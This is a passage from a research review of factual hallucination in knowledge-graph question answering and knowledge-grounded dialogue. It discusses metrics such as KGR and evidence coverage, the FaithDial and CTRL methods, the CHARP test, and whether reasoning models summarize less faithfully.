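The paper's Knowledge-Grounded Rate (KGR) measures how much answers depend on the graph. An answer scores 1 if it comes entirely from queries to the graph, 0.5 if the queries supply candidates but the model chooses among them from memory, and 0 if the model answers from memory alone. KGR is the average score. If five of ten answers come entirely from the graph, two are mixed and three come from memory, KGR is (5 + 1 + 0) / 10 = 60%.

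On CWQ, with GPT-4.1-mini as the language model, Think-on-Graph had a KGR of 30.3%, Plan-on-Graph 37.1% and CCoR 69.1%. Models with no graph have a KGR of zero by definition, but they still reached an F1 of about 47 on WebQSP, so a method can get much of its accuracy on that test without using the graph.

KGR records where an answer came from but doesn't check whether the evidence was right. A query for the wrong relation still gets a full score if it runs and the system uses its result. RouterKGQA has the same weakness. A small model writes a path, and a larger model repairs it only if it leads nowhere in the graph. This takes only 1.15 model calls per question, but the larger model doesn't repair a path that runs and returns the wrong result.

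A question can also leave a condition unstated. "Who is the U.S. president?" matches everyone who has held the office unless the query adds a date. RouterKGQA trains its small model to write such conditions. It reached an F1 of 83.8 on CWQ, compared with 62.9 for GCR. Other changes may account for part of the difference, but GCR has no step that checks a date or nationality against the graph.

### Correct, reached and supported answers

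*Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates three properties of an answer that simpler tests combine. An answer is correct if it matches the reference answer. It is reached if the reference answer appears in what the agent retrieved. It is supported if the retrieved triples are together enough to derive it.

Suppose a user asks an agent for the genre of the novel that Roald Dahl published in 1964. The evidence consists of three triples, which give the author, year and genre of *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. The agent could correctly answer "fantasy" from memory, or by looking up only the genre of *The BFG*, which is the wrong book. Its answer is supported only if it retrieves all three triples. Search-connected assistants have a similar problem when they make a correct statement but cite a page that doesn't support it.

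Sun and colleagues measure the evidence with a coverage score:

coverage = |T ∩ S| / |S|

S is the set of triples needed to support the answer, and T is the set of triples the agent retrieved. An agent that finds the author and genre of *Charlie* but not its year has a coverage of 2/3.

FoG trains small language models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to query a graph. To create questions with known evidence, a larger model starts from a simple question and replaces a name in it with a description that requires another lookup. It records the necessary triples as it goes. During training, the agent earns rewards for a correct answer, for reaching the answer and for making valid queries. It also earns an evidence reward the first time it retrieves each necessary triple. With a reward for every retrieval, 29.4% of queries fetched a triple the agent already had, compared with 8.6% when only the first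 retrieval earned one.

The next table shows results on two sets of questions about Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. GTSQA has the harder questions. KG-R1 is an earlier trained agent.

| Agent | Correct, WikiWebQuestions | Correct, GTSQA | Reached, WikiWebQuestions | Reached, GTSQA | Coverage, WikiWebQuestions | Coverage, GTSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-on-Graph | 71.89% | 39.33% | 75.66% | 35.70% | 69.85% | 25.38% |
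| Think-on-Graph | 72.75% | 42.36% | 73.53% | 50.99% | 68.79% | 37.34% |
| KG-R1 | 73.01% | 47.73% | 82.28% | 61.41% | 74.50% | 54.05% |
| FoG without the evidence reward | 74.35% | 46.97% | 83.17% | 61.02% | 72.91% | 51.43% |
| FoG | 76.93% | 50.52% | 86.35% | 65.34% | 78.34% | 58.64% |

The evidence reward raised coverage from 72.91% to 78.34% on WikiWebQuestions and from 51.43% to 58.64% on GTSQA. The versions with and without the reward started from the same model and used the same data, so the reward very likely caused the gains. Accuracy also rose, by 2.6 and 3.6 points, which suggests that retrieving better evidence doesn't have to make answers less accurate.

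Coverage is the share of necessary triples that an agent finds, not the share of its answers that are supported. If an agent finds two of three necessary triples for every question, its coverage is 67%, but none of its answers has complete evidence. Coverage also depends on which triples are counted as necessary, and a question may have more than one good line of evidence. For WikiWebQuestions, the team constructed these sets with help from a language model, which agreed with human annotators on 93% of 200 paths.

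The table also shows that Plan-on-Graph gave more correct answers on GTSQA than it retrieved, so at least 9.2% of its correct answers never appeared in anything it retrieved. FoG retrieved the right answer for 65.3% of the questions but gave it for only 50.5%, so for at least 14.8% of questions it retrieved the right answer and then gave a different one.

### After writing: checking one claim at a time

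A large language model can rewrite or remove a whole claim, which Neural Path Hunter cannot do. In *Fine-Refine* (Chen, Gan and Purver, 2026), a model splits a dialogue reply into its smallest claims, about eight on average. The system retrieves four Wikipedia passages for each claim, and the model labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. It then rewrites the reply using these labels and a fluency score for each claim. The process runs up to three times.

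Fine-Refine checks claims against passages rather than paths, even on OpenDialKG, where paths are available. It is grouped with Neural Path Hunter because both correct a response after it is drafted, but its results don't show how well a graph would work as the source.

The main measure is the share of verifiable claims that are supported. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this share rose from 73.22% to 80.85% on HybriDialogue, a set of conversations based on text and tables, with most of the gain in the first round. On OpenDialKG, it rose from 84.16% to 87.91%.

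These percentages exclude claims that the passages neither supported nor contradicted, which made up about half of all claims on HybriDialogue. Combining the paper's two scores gives a rough breakdown of all the claims.

| Claims on HybriDialogue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 33% | 42% |
| Refuted | 12% | 10% |
| Not enough information | 54% | 48% |

The share of refuted claims fell by only about two percentage points. Fine-Refine mostly replaced or removed claims that the passages neither supported nor refuted, some of which may have been true. This still makes the reply more faithful, because more of it is supported by a source.

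Checking claims separately seems to matter. A method that gave the same model the same evidence but critiqued the reply as a whole reached only 75.66% on HybriDialogue, and its share of unsettled claims rose.

Fine-Refine made replies slightly less natural, according to a language model used as a judge. In one example, the conversation had already explained that the decans were 36 groups of stars in Egyptian astronomy, but the draft reply referred to "36 signs in the decan". Fine-Refine corrected this to 36 decans. The judge lowered the naturalness score from 2.56 to 2.02, although the new sentence reads at least as well, so some of the reported loss may reflect the judge's errors.

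*KG-Guard* (2026) is a closer successor to Neural Path Hunter because it uses the graph to flag individual wrong answers. The language model then revises its answer set. This raised F1 from 59.5 to 72.5 on WebQSP and from 57.2 to 71.7 on CWQ. As with Fine-Refine, the first revision produced the largest gains.

### Facts missing from the graph

All these methods depend on what the graph contains. If it doesn't record that Dahl wrote *The Witches*, GCR's tree blocks that title just as it blocks *The Time Machine*. The tree also has no branch for a missing answer, so the small model has to finish some path even when none of them answers the question. An empty query result doesn't prove that a claim is false, as the survey by Liu and colleagues points out. The fact may be missing from the graph, or the agent may have queried the wrong relation.

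Researchers test this by deleting facts from the graph. *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025) describes versions of the usual question sets that remove 20%, 40% or 60% of the triples needed for each question, along with any other relations between the same pairs of entities. With 40% removed, every graph-based method in *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) did worse. Think-on-Graph was especially vulnerable because a broken path can end its search early. Plan-on-Graph can sometimes go back and find another route.

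One remedy is to let the language model fill the gap, as Generate-on-Graph does by adding triples from parametric memory, but the answer may then rest on a fact the model invented. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) therefore measures whether each added triple matches one that the researchers deleted and whether a Wikipedia passage supports it. A triple that passes only the first test is correct, but the user has no way to check it.

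A safer remedy, which Sun and colleagues suggest as an extension of FoG, is to search text when the graph lacks the needed facts. Think-on-Graph 2.0 already combines the two sources by reading text about an entity before it explores the graph.

Answering questions when facts have been deleted at random is probably easier than answering them when facts are really missing from the graph. A language model may remember many of the deleted triples, since they come from well-known question sets. Facts that nobody has added to a graph are more likely to concern obscure people and places, which the model also knows less about. Graphs also go out of date. Freebase, which WebQSP and CWQ depend on, has accepted no new facts since 2015.

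### From questions to conversations

A benchmark question usually names an entity and has a fixed set of answers, which the graph is known to contain unless researchers have removed some. In the 2026 workshop paper *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*, Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose point out that general chatbots rarely work under these conditions. For example, a user may ask for common uses of a microwave oven. A system that retrieves one fact from a graph might answer only that microwaves reheat food. A model that writes freely and checks afterwards can give a fuller answer, but it may add that microwaves are the best kitchen appliance, which no triple can support or refute.

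Dolci and colleagues propose separating factual claims from opinions and checking the factual ones against several graphs. They haven't yet built or tested the full system, and searching large graphs for every claim could be too slow for a live conversation.

The results for GCR, CCoR and FoG are therefore good evidence that a model can find and follow paths, but weak evidence about how faithful a chatbot would be over a whole conversation. Ji and colleagues met part of this difficulty when they tested ChatGPT on 50 turns from OpenDialKG. In one turn, the supplied triple linked the singer Luke Bryan to "We Rode in Trucks". ChatGPT mentioned that song and added "Country Girl (Shake It for Me)", which is also his. The triple doesn't support the second title, so the reply counts as a hallucination, although it is true and suits a conversation about his music.

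## Why do models invent facts even when given the right text?

Chatbots from around 2020 invented facts partly because they learned to from people, including the wizards who added facts and personal remarks that weren't in their source. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) measured how common these additions are in the datasets Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat.

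### Five labels for a reply

Two annotators with a background in linguistics read 200 human replies from each dataset. They compared each reply with its knowledge snippet and gave it one of five labels. The examples here come from Wizard of Wikipedia.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | The snippet supports everything in the reply | The snippet describes dragons as legendary creatures in the myths of many cultures, and the reply repeats this |
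| Partly hallucinated | The snippet supports some of the reply | The reply agrees that people portray romance as something impossible (unsupported), then lists what love includes (supported) |
| Wholly hallucinated | The snippet supports none of it | The snippet is about time-travel stories in general, and the reply names a favourite, *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban* |
| Generic | The reply contains no factual information | "Are you a fan of hard rock?" |
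| Uncooperative | The snippet supports the reply, but the reply ignores the other speaker | Someone who can't find a job asks what the wizard does, and the wizard explains the purpose of marketing |

More than 60% of the replies in each dataset were at least partly hallucinated.

| Dataset | Entailed | Partly hallucinated | Wholly hallucinated | All hallucinated | Generic | Uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
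| Wizard of Wikipedia | 24.1% | 42.3% | 19.7% | 62.0% | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| CMU-DoG | 16.2% | 5.1% | 61.4% | 66.5% | 13.2% | 4.1% |
| Topical-Chat | 22.9% | 17.1% | 46.8% | 63.9% | 12.7% | 0.5% |

In Wizard of Wikipedia, workers usually mixed supported and unsupported material. In CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, they more often wrote replies that used nothing from the snippet. Snippets averaged 215 words in CMU-DoG and 300 in Topical-Chat, compared with 27 in Wizard of Wikipedia, so workers may not have read the longer ones closely.

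Four crowdworkers, whom the team had tested and trained, then labelled 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and found hallucinations in 74.4% of them. The difference from the linguists' 62.0% is too large to be chance, so the two groups probably applied the labels differently. The linguists agreed with each other more often than the crowdworkers did (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 against 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement), so 62.0% is the better estimate for the replies the linguists read.

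### Opinions count as hallucinations

The annotators judged only whether replies were faithful to the snippet, not whether they were true, so these figures are not the share of replies that contain a false statement.

About half of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia (50.9%) were what the audit calls disclosure, meaning opinions, feelings and personal experiences. The shares were 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in Topical-Chat. A rough calculation for Wizard of Wikipedia is

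0.62 × 0.509 ≈ 0.32

About 32% of all replies departed from the source mainly by being personal, and about 30% did so in other ways, such as adding outside facts or agreeing with something the snippet didn't support. It's fine for a person to name their favourite film, but it's a problem when a chatbot learns to do the same. One model trained on these conversations was asked whether it had considered becoming a paramedic, and it replied that it was a nurse.

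The test also checks facts only against the sentence the wizard clicked on, so a fact from the next sentence would count as unsupported. However, Dziri and colleagues left out the turns in which the wizard had chosen no sentence, so those turns don't inflate the figure.

The 62% is therefore a good measure of how often the dataset trains a model to add information that isn't in its input sentence, but not of how often the workers were wrong.

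### GPT-2 adds more than people did

The team next trained several models on each dataset, and the same two linguists labelled 200 replies from each model. DoHA is a model based on BART that uses separate attention for the document and the conversation. The table shows the results for Wizard of Wikipedia.

| Writer | Partly hallucinated | Wholly hallucinated | All hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
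| People | 42.3% | 19.7% | 62.0% |
| DoHA | 28.9% | 39.6% | 68.5% |
| GPT-2 | 15.2% | 66.0% | 81.2% |

GPT-2 hallucinated in 81.2% of its replies, 19.2 percentage points more than the people whose replies it was trained on. Dziri and colleagues call this amplification. The 19.2 points combine full and partial hallucination, although they describe the figure as a rise in "full hallucination". Full hallucination, where nothing in the reply is supported, rose much more, from 19.7% to 66.0%. In one such reply, GPT-2 was given a definition of cinematography and wrote that it was studying the subject and had been a photographer for over 15 years.

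The pattern was similar on the other datasets, where GPT-2 hallucinated in 81.5% of replies on CMU-DoG and 79.0% on Topical-Chat. A third model, CTRL, was trained to stay close to its source. It hallucinated in only 36.0% of its Wizard of Wikipedia replies, though many of the remaining replies were uncooperative.

The human replies came from the training conversations and the models' replies from the test conversations, so the comparison isn't exact. But the choice of conversations is unlikely to explain an increase this large for GPT-2, repeated on three datasets.

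### Which explanations researchers have tested

If a model only copied its training data, hallucinations would be about as common in its output as in the data. Dziri and colleagues suggested four reasons why models might hallucinate more than that, but left investigating all four to later work.

One reason is the training objective, which severely penalizes a model for assigning almost no probability to a human reply. Even a few odd replies in the training data can therefore push the model to give similar replies some probability. Loss truncation, which drops the training examples with the highest error, partially tests this explanation, and it reduced hallucination in a later experiment.

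Another possible reason is exposure bias. During training, the model always continues from words that a person wrote, but in use it continues from its own. Once it has written "I'm a nurse and", it is likely to continue with more about nursing, whatever the snippet contains. The audit didn't test this explanation or the suggestion that models carry over habits from the internet text they were trained on before any training on conversations.

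Of the possible explanations, the rule for picking words has the most direct evidence. Neural Path Hunter found that nucleus sampling produced more hallucinations than greedy decoding. The models in the audit used nucleus sampling, so some of the amplification probably comes from that setting.

In *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose that irrelevant details in the source can also cause invented facts by triggering the model's own stored associations. In their example, a user who admires Leonardo and Raphael asks who painted the *Sistine Madonna*. If the supplied text lists the painting among Raphael's works, the model answers correctly. If the text also mentions that Raphael learned from Michelangelo's work in the Sistine Chapel, the model says that Michelangelo painted it, even though the right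 answer is still in the text.

To counter this, the team runs the model twice at each word, once normally and once with the same text and question but almost none of the earlier conversation. It then picks the word with the highest value of

p(word | conversation, text) − λ p(word | text and question only)

The subtraction penalizes words that the text alone makes likely. In a made-up example, the normal run gives "Michelangelo" 0.5 and "Raphael" 0.4, and the run without the earlier conversation gives them 0.6 and 0.2. With λ at 0.5, "Michelangelo" scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and "Raphael" scores 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the model writes "Raphael". λ shrinks as the reply grows, because both runs read the words written so far and their inputs become more alike.

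Yu and colleagues report that this subtraction reduced hallucination in Chinese language models without making the conversation much worse. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the subtraction favours words that suit the conversation and could help for other reasons.

### Editing the human replies

The effect of the training data is easier to test, because researchers can correct the replies in the data, retrain the same model and see what changes. Dziri and colleagues did this with FaithDial, a set of 5,649 conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia with corrected replies.

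Crowdworkers labelled each of the wizard's replies and then edited the faulty ones. They replaced anything the snippet didn't support with something it did, in their own words because the rules forbade copying. If the snippet couldn't answer a question, workers had to say so in the edited reply and then offer something the snippet did contain. They also added content to generic replies and made uncooperative ones fit the conversation.

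In one conversation, a user who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The snippet defines surfing as riding the forward or deep face of a moving wave, which usually carries the surfer towards the shore.

| | The wizard's reply |
|---|---|
| Before | Loves to surf, finds riding the forward face of a wave exhilarating, and asks whether there are many sharks nearby |
| After | Can't surf because it is a virtual bot, is sorry about the user's fear, and explains that a surfer rides the forward or deep face of a wave, which typically takes them close to shore |

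The user had next asked where the wizard liked to surf, which no longer made sense, so a worker changed it to a question about waves outside the ocean. The workers edited 84.7% of the wizards' replies but 28.1% of the other speakers' lines.

Three new workers checked 500 of the edited replies and judged 94.4% of them faithful. They must have applied the definition somewhat leniently, because a sentence about surfing doesn't entail that the speaker is a bot or that it is sorry. In practice, FaithDial allows a chatbot to make polite remarks and true statements about itself.

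### Training a model to tell the two apart

Because FaithDial has a faithful and an unfaithful version of many replies, it can also teach a model the difference. The team added a contrastive loss, known as InfoNCE, to the usual training:

L = −log [ exp(c · x⁺) / Σ exp(c · x′) ]

Here c is a vector for the conversation and snippet, x⁺ is the vector for the faithful reply, and the sum runs over that reply and up to eight unfaithful ones. The loss has the same form as the one that trained Neural Path Hunter to pick the right entity, but it compares whole replies.

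Some of the unfaithful replies are originals that workers had marked as hallucinated. The team generated others by changing a verb or a name in the snippet and giving the altered snippet to a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. These replies read normally but don't match the real snippet, so a model can't reject them just for being clumsy or off topic.

### From 55.8% to 19.9%

To compare the two datasets, the team trained Google's language model T5 on each. For each model, three people rated each of 200 replies to conversations from FaithDial's test set.

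| Training data | Training method | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | standard | 55.8% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | loss truncation | 42.5% |
| FaithDial | standard | 23.2% |
| FaithDial | loss truncation | 24.2% |
| FaithDial | contrastive loss | 19.9% |

Replacing the training data while keeping the model and method the same lowered the hallucination rate from 55.8% to 23.2%. This is strong evidence that the human replies in the original data caused much of the hallucination, especially as FaithDial's training set is only about a third as large. Loss truncation, which drops the worst-fitting examples, provides further evidence because it helped with the original data but made no clear difference with the edited data, where few bad examples remained.

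The further fall to 19.9% with the contrastive loss is much less certain. Dziri and colleagues mark it as statistically significant, but they also mark a difference of less than one percentage point as significant, which is hard to believe with 200 replies per model.

The improvement also carried over to conversations that nobody had edited. On Topical-Chat, T5 hallucinated in 71.4% of replies after training on Topical-Chat itself and in 41.0% after training on FaithDial. On CMU-DoG, the figures were 68.4% and 48.4%.

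However, bad data can't be the only cause. Only 5.6% of the edited replies that workers checked were hallucinated, but the model trained on them hallucinated in 23.2% of its own replies. Better data did not narrow the gap between the model and the people it imitated, which is about as wide as it was for GPT-2 in the audit. Some of the untested explanations, such as exposure bias or patterns learned in earlier training, may account for the remaining hallucinations.

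The edited data also seems to have taught models to say when they can't answer. On 200 questions that the snippet couldn't answer, people judged 83.2% of replies appropriate when T5 was trained on FaithDial with the contrastive loss, compared with 33.3% when it was trained on Wizard of Wikipedia with loss truncation. The two models differ in both data and training method, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The data is probably the main reason, because nearly half of a sample of FaithDial conversations included questions the snippet couldn't answer, and the edited replies show how to respond to them. Loss truncation can only remove bad examples from the existing data.

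### Do current models still add things?

Today's assistants did not learn to chat from these datasets, so crowdworkers' remarks about surfing can't explain their mistakes. The assistants add unsupported material much less often than GPT-2 did, but they still do it when given the whole source.

Summaries are a good test of this because everything the model needs is in its input. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had 28 models summarize 1,800 conversations, including casual chats, medical consultations and meetings. Another language model split every summary into single claims and checked each against the conversation. The average share of supported claims ranged from 91.0% for GLM-Z1-9B, a small open model, to 96.4% for GPT-5.

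Summaries contained about 22 claims on average, so a model with 95% of its claims supported would add or misstate about one thing per summary. Some of these apparent errors may be the checker's mistakes. The models were usually least faithful on casual chats, even though these were the shortest conversations.

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, counts summaries that contain hallucinations instead of individual claims. In its late-2025 test, which uses more than 7,700 articles, it tells the model to use only the given passage, without inference or outside knowledge. The company's own classifier flagged more than 10% of the summaries from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4, and 13.6% of those from Gemini 3 Pro. It flagged only 3.3% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much smaller and cheaper model.

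### Does reasoning make it worse?

Most of the models with high hallucination rates in Vectara's ranking are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. This is odd because such models usually do better on difficult tasks. Vectara had noticed something similar in early 2025, when *Deepseek-R1 hallucinates more than Deepseek-V3* reported a rate of 14.3% for the reasoning model R1, much higher than for V3, its predecessor without reasoning.

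The models in these comparisons differ in many ways. Zhou and colleagues provide more closely matched pairs, including versions of Qwen3-235B and GLM-4.6 with and without reasoning. Completeness is the share of the conversation's key facts that the summary includes.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Completeness | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 59.8% → 68.9% | 95.3% → 93.9% |
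| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 60.1% → 71.7% | 96.2% → 95.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 57.3% → 61.7% | 95.5% → 95.5% |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 59.6% → 81.7% | 96.3% → 96.4% |

Reasoning clearly helped the models find the important facts, but it didn't make their claims more faithful. For Qwen3-235B, the share of unsupported claims rose from 4.7% to 6.1%, an increase of nearly a third. The other changes were tiny or absent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning "paradoxically increases the risk of hallucinations", but this is too strong because two of the four pairs in the table show no increase.

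Other studies have conflicting results on reasoning models. *Reasoning or Not?* (2025) found that they often summarized dialogue worse than strong ordinary models did, producing wordy and factually inconsistent summaries. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* compared 37 models and found that the reasoning models were better at avoiding hallucinations, though its ranking covers factual errors as well as departures from a source.

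In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) found that GPT-5 was more faithful to the source text than GPT-4.1 with each of eight prompting methods. People also rated it the most faithful of the five systems they judged. But when the researchers raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, its faithfulness fell on automatic measures, while summary quality stayed about the same. So GPT-5 may be faithful for reasons unrelated to how long it reasons.

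Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no steady pattern between reasoning length and faithfulness. With the longest reasoning on scientific papers, it got its best score on one automatic measure of faithfulness and its worst on another. At least one of these measures must be misleading, so small changes on either deserve little weight.

The effect of extended reasoning may depend on what the model has to do with the text. In *HalluWorld*, it reduced Claude Opus 4.6's errors about things the model could read directly from 3.7% to 1.7%. But on questions about cause and effect, where the model had to work out what would happen, errors rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. A plausible explanation is that longer reasoning gives a model time to reread the source, but also more opportunities to invent intermediate events.

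In *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, Daitx and Amar (2025) tested models on questions about visas and admissions, with official references supplied. Reasoning models tended to add plausible requirements that the references didn't list. If the reference lists a passport and proof of funds, such a model might add travel insurance. The results varied with the measure, however, and the reasoning versions of GPT were among the best on one that examined answers piece by piece. Daitx and Amar work for a company that advises international students.

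### Invented steps behind correct answers

A model can also add unsupported claims in its reasoning that never reach the answer. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people check 2,044 reasoning steps that ten models wrote about supplied texts. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, 44–49% of steps were unfaithful to the text. Some steps added outside knowledge or invented a fact, while others attached a real fact to the wrong person or wrongly stated that information was missing.

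Those rates are much higher than a user would normally see, because Pham and colleagues chose examples on which automatic judges had disagreed. A more useful finding is that 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer, so a test that checks only answers would have passed them.

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which also rewards every step that led to them. If a model invents a fact, ignores it and answers correctly, training makes the invention more likely next time. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in small reasoning models in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters gave faithful answers to 67.4% of questions about news articles, but every sentence of its reasoning was faithful in only 6.0% of cases. Counting only the sentences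 that mattered to the answer raised that figure to 39.1%.

The team tested whether the invented steps were harmless by taking cases where the answer was right and having GPT-5.2 write new questions about the invented part. The small model then gave unfaithful answers 59.5% of the time. The rate for ordinary questions is probably lower, because the team kept only the question that caused the most errors out of five written for each case. Still, the invented steps often reflected a misreading of the article.

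This is a modern version of the problem in Wizard of Wikipedia, where the training data contained unsupported remarks for the model to copy, except that the model now produces the unsupported material itself and the reward reinforces it. Nie and colleagues trained only small models, so it is unknown whether this explains the errors of the largest ones.

Their remedy also resembles FaithDial's, because it corrects the bad examples and contrasts them with good ones. A checking model labels each sentence of the reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. When the answer is correct, each faithful sentence gets a reward of 1 and each unfaithful one gets a penalty of 1. The system also cuts the reasoning off just before its first unfaithful sentence and has the model continue from there. This produces two versions with the same beginning, which are compared during training.

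Nie and colleagues found that rewarding only the final answer made the reasoning less faithful, even though it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's share of faithful answers from 66.2% to 77.3% on average over five sets of questions. Rewarding the reasoning steps as well raised that share to 79.8% and reduced hallucinations in the reasoning.

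## What does a chatbot lose when it is held to its source?

A chatbot that recited its knowledge snippet after every message would never hallucinate under Dziri and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, but it would be useless to talk to. Some methods that reduce hallucination make models more likely to do this, and others make them decline questions they could have answered.

### Labels that steer the reply

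CTRL, the model that hallucinated least in the audit of Wizard of Wikipedia, shows the problem most clearly. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) described the method in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*. They wanted to train on the wizards' replies without teaching a model to make personal remarks. An automatic classifier judged that only 23% of the replies followed from the snippet, so dropping the unsupported ones would have removed most of the data. Instead, they kept all the replies and had a program attach three labels to each one.

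| Label | What the program checks in the human reply | Setting when the chatbot is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Objective voice | Whether it contains a first-person singular pronoun, such as "I" | No first person |
| Word overlap | What share of its words appear in the snippet (low, medium or high) | High |
| Entailment | Whether a classifier judges that the snippet entails it | Entailed |

The labels go in front of the model's input as control tokens, and training minimizes the usual error for predicting the next word:

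L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x, e, c)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the words of the reply, x is the conversation, e is the snippet and c is the set of labels. A wizard's remark about loving to surf always comes with the first-person label, so the model learns to make such remarks when given that label. In use, there is no human reply to check, so the system sets all three labels to the values in the last column.

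With T5 as the base model, the share of replies that the classifier judged entailed rose from 44.4% to 89.4%. This was expected because the same classifier had set the labels, so human ratings are better evidence. Three people rated each of 100 replies per system from 1 to 5. "Resampling" means drawing replies until one passes all three checks, up to a limit of ten.

| T5 with | Relevance | Faithfulness | Objectivity |
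|---|---|---|---|
| no control | 4.84 | 3.66 | 2.82 |
| resampling | 4.77 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| control tokens | 4.66 | 4.64 | 4.53 |
| both | 4.82 | 4.42 | 4.30 |

The control tokens raised faithfulness by almost a full point and lowered relevance by 0.18. The drop in relevance looks small on these figures, and adding resampling removed nearly all of it.

The sample replies are less reassuring. In one chat, a speaker admires someone who rides a unicycle and says even riding a bike is hard. GPT-2 with control tokens replies that people have also used unicycles in activities similar to mountain biking. In another, a user asks when the chemist Ernest Beaux made Chanel's first perfume. T5 without control replies that he was making it in the 1920s. With control, it repeats the entire snippet about Coco Chanel feeling that the time was right for a scent to suit the flapper and the spirit of the 1920s,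 so the user has to pick out the decade.

The audit by Dziri and colleagues found a much greater loss. Linguists labelled many of CTRL's faithful replies uncooperative because the replies ignored the other speaker.

| Writer, Wizard of Wikipedia | Hallucinated | Uncooperative | Faithful and cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 8.5% | 24.1% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 3.6% | 11.7% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 42.0% | 19.5% |

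CTRL's share of replies with hallucinations was 45 percentage points lower than plain GPT-2's, but its share of replies that were both faithful and cooperative was only 8 points higher. Most of the uncooperative replies copied much or all of the snippet. The word-overlap label encourages copying, because the surest way to avoid words outside the snippet is to repeat it.

The audit built CTRL on GPT-2 rather than T5, which may be one reason its results look worse than the ratings Rashkin and colleagues collected. On CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, CTRL still hallucinated in about two thirds of its replies, and another 17.0% and 20.7%, respectively, were uncooperative, so it had much of the drawback with much less of the benefit.

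### A perfect score without reading the conversation

FaithDial was supposed to avoid this, since its rules forbade copying. In *CHARP*, Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained on it had instead learned to ignore the user. They trained GODEL, a dialogue model, on FaithDial and then deleted the conversation from its input, leaving only the snippet. FaithDial's critic flagged 0.3% of replies when the model had the whole conversation and 0.0% when it had none of it.

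The model made some use of the conversation. Without it, BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the human reply, fell from 15.5 to 13.1. With only the last two turns, the score was still 15.1, so older turns hardly mattered. This could be a fault of the model, or FaithDial's conversations may rarely require remembering earlier turns.

To separate the two, Ghaddar and colleagues built a test in which the earlier conversation does matter. Annotators rewrote the snippet in each of 1,080 FaithDial examples to contain one relevant fact and one distracting one, and wrote two versions of the user's last message.

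In one example, the user mentions early on that their sister is a baker for Ladurée in France. In the hard version, the user finally asks whether she could work in a different country with great opportunities for bakers. In the easy version, the user asks about a country "other than France". According to the snippet, France has 34,000 bakeries, while Germany has about 10,000 and bread is a significant part of its cuisine. The right answer is Germany in both versions, but in the hard one the chatbot has to use the earlier message to rule out France. Other examples depend on the user's favourite colour, mentioned earlier, or on the fact that Paris is in France.

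FLAN-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, answered the hard version by listing the bakeries of both countries. Human raters sorted replies from FLAN-T5 and GODEL after both models had been trained on FaithDial.

| Type of reply | FLAN-T5, easy | FLAN-T5, hard | GODEL, easy | GODEL, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 23% | 10% | 21% | 13% |
| Repeats the whole snippet | 49% | 49% | 34% | 36% |
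| Repeats only the irrelevant part | 20% | 20% | 32% | 31% |
| Says it doesn't know, but repeats some or all of the snippet | 3% | 14% | 7% | 12% |
| Combines the two facts wrongly | 4% | 7% | 6% | 7% |
| Adds unsupported material, or other error | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Almost none of the replies added anything to the source, so the chatbots do very well on the usual measure of hallucination, but only 10–13% of their replies were correct on the hard version.

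However, the models also failed most of the easy examples, where the last message contained everything they needed. Forgetting the earlier conversation can therefore explain only the drop from the easy version to the hard one, which is 13 points for FLAN-T5 and 8 for GODEL. The larger problem is that the models repeated the snippet whatever the user had asked. Training on FaithDial may have taught them to do this. Its snippets normally contain no distracting fact, so a good reply can paraphrase the whole snippet, whereas CHARP requires the model to pick out the relevant fact.

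The raters were also strict, marking a reply that lists the bakeries of France and Germany as wrong even though a patient user could work out the answer from it. A reply that mentions only France is much worse, and 20–32% of replies were of that kind.

Replies that claim ignorance probably increase because FaithDial teaches models to admit when the snippet can't answer a question. On the hard version, a model that doesn't connect the question with the earlier conversation may wrongly conclude that the snippet can't answer it.

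### The opposite mistake

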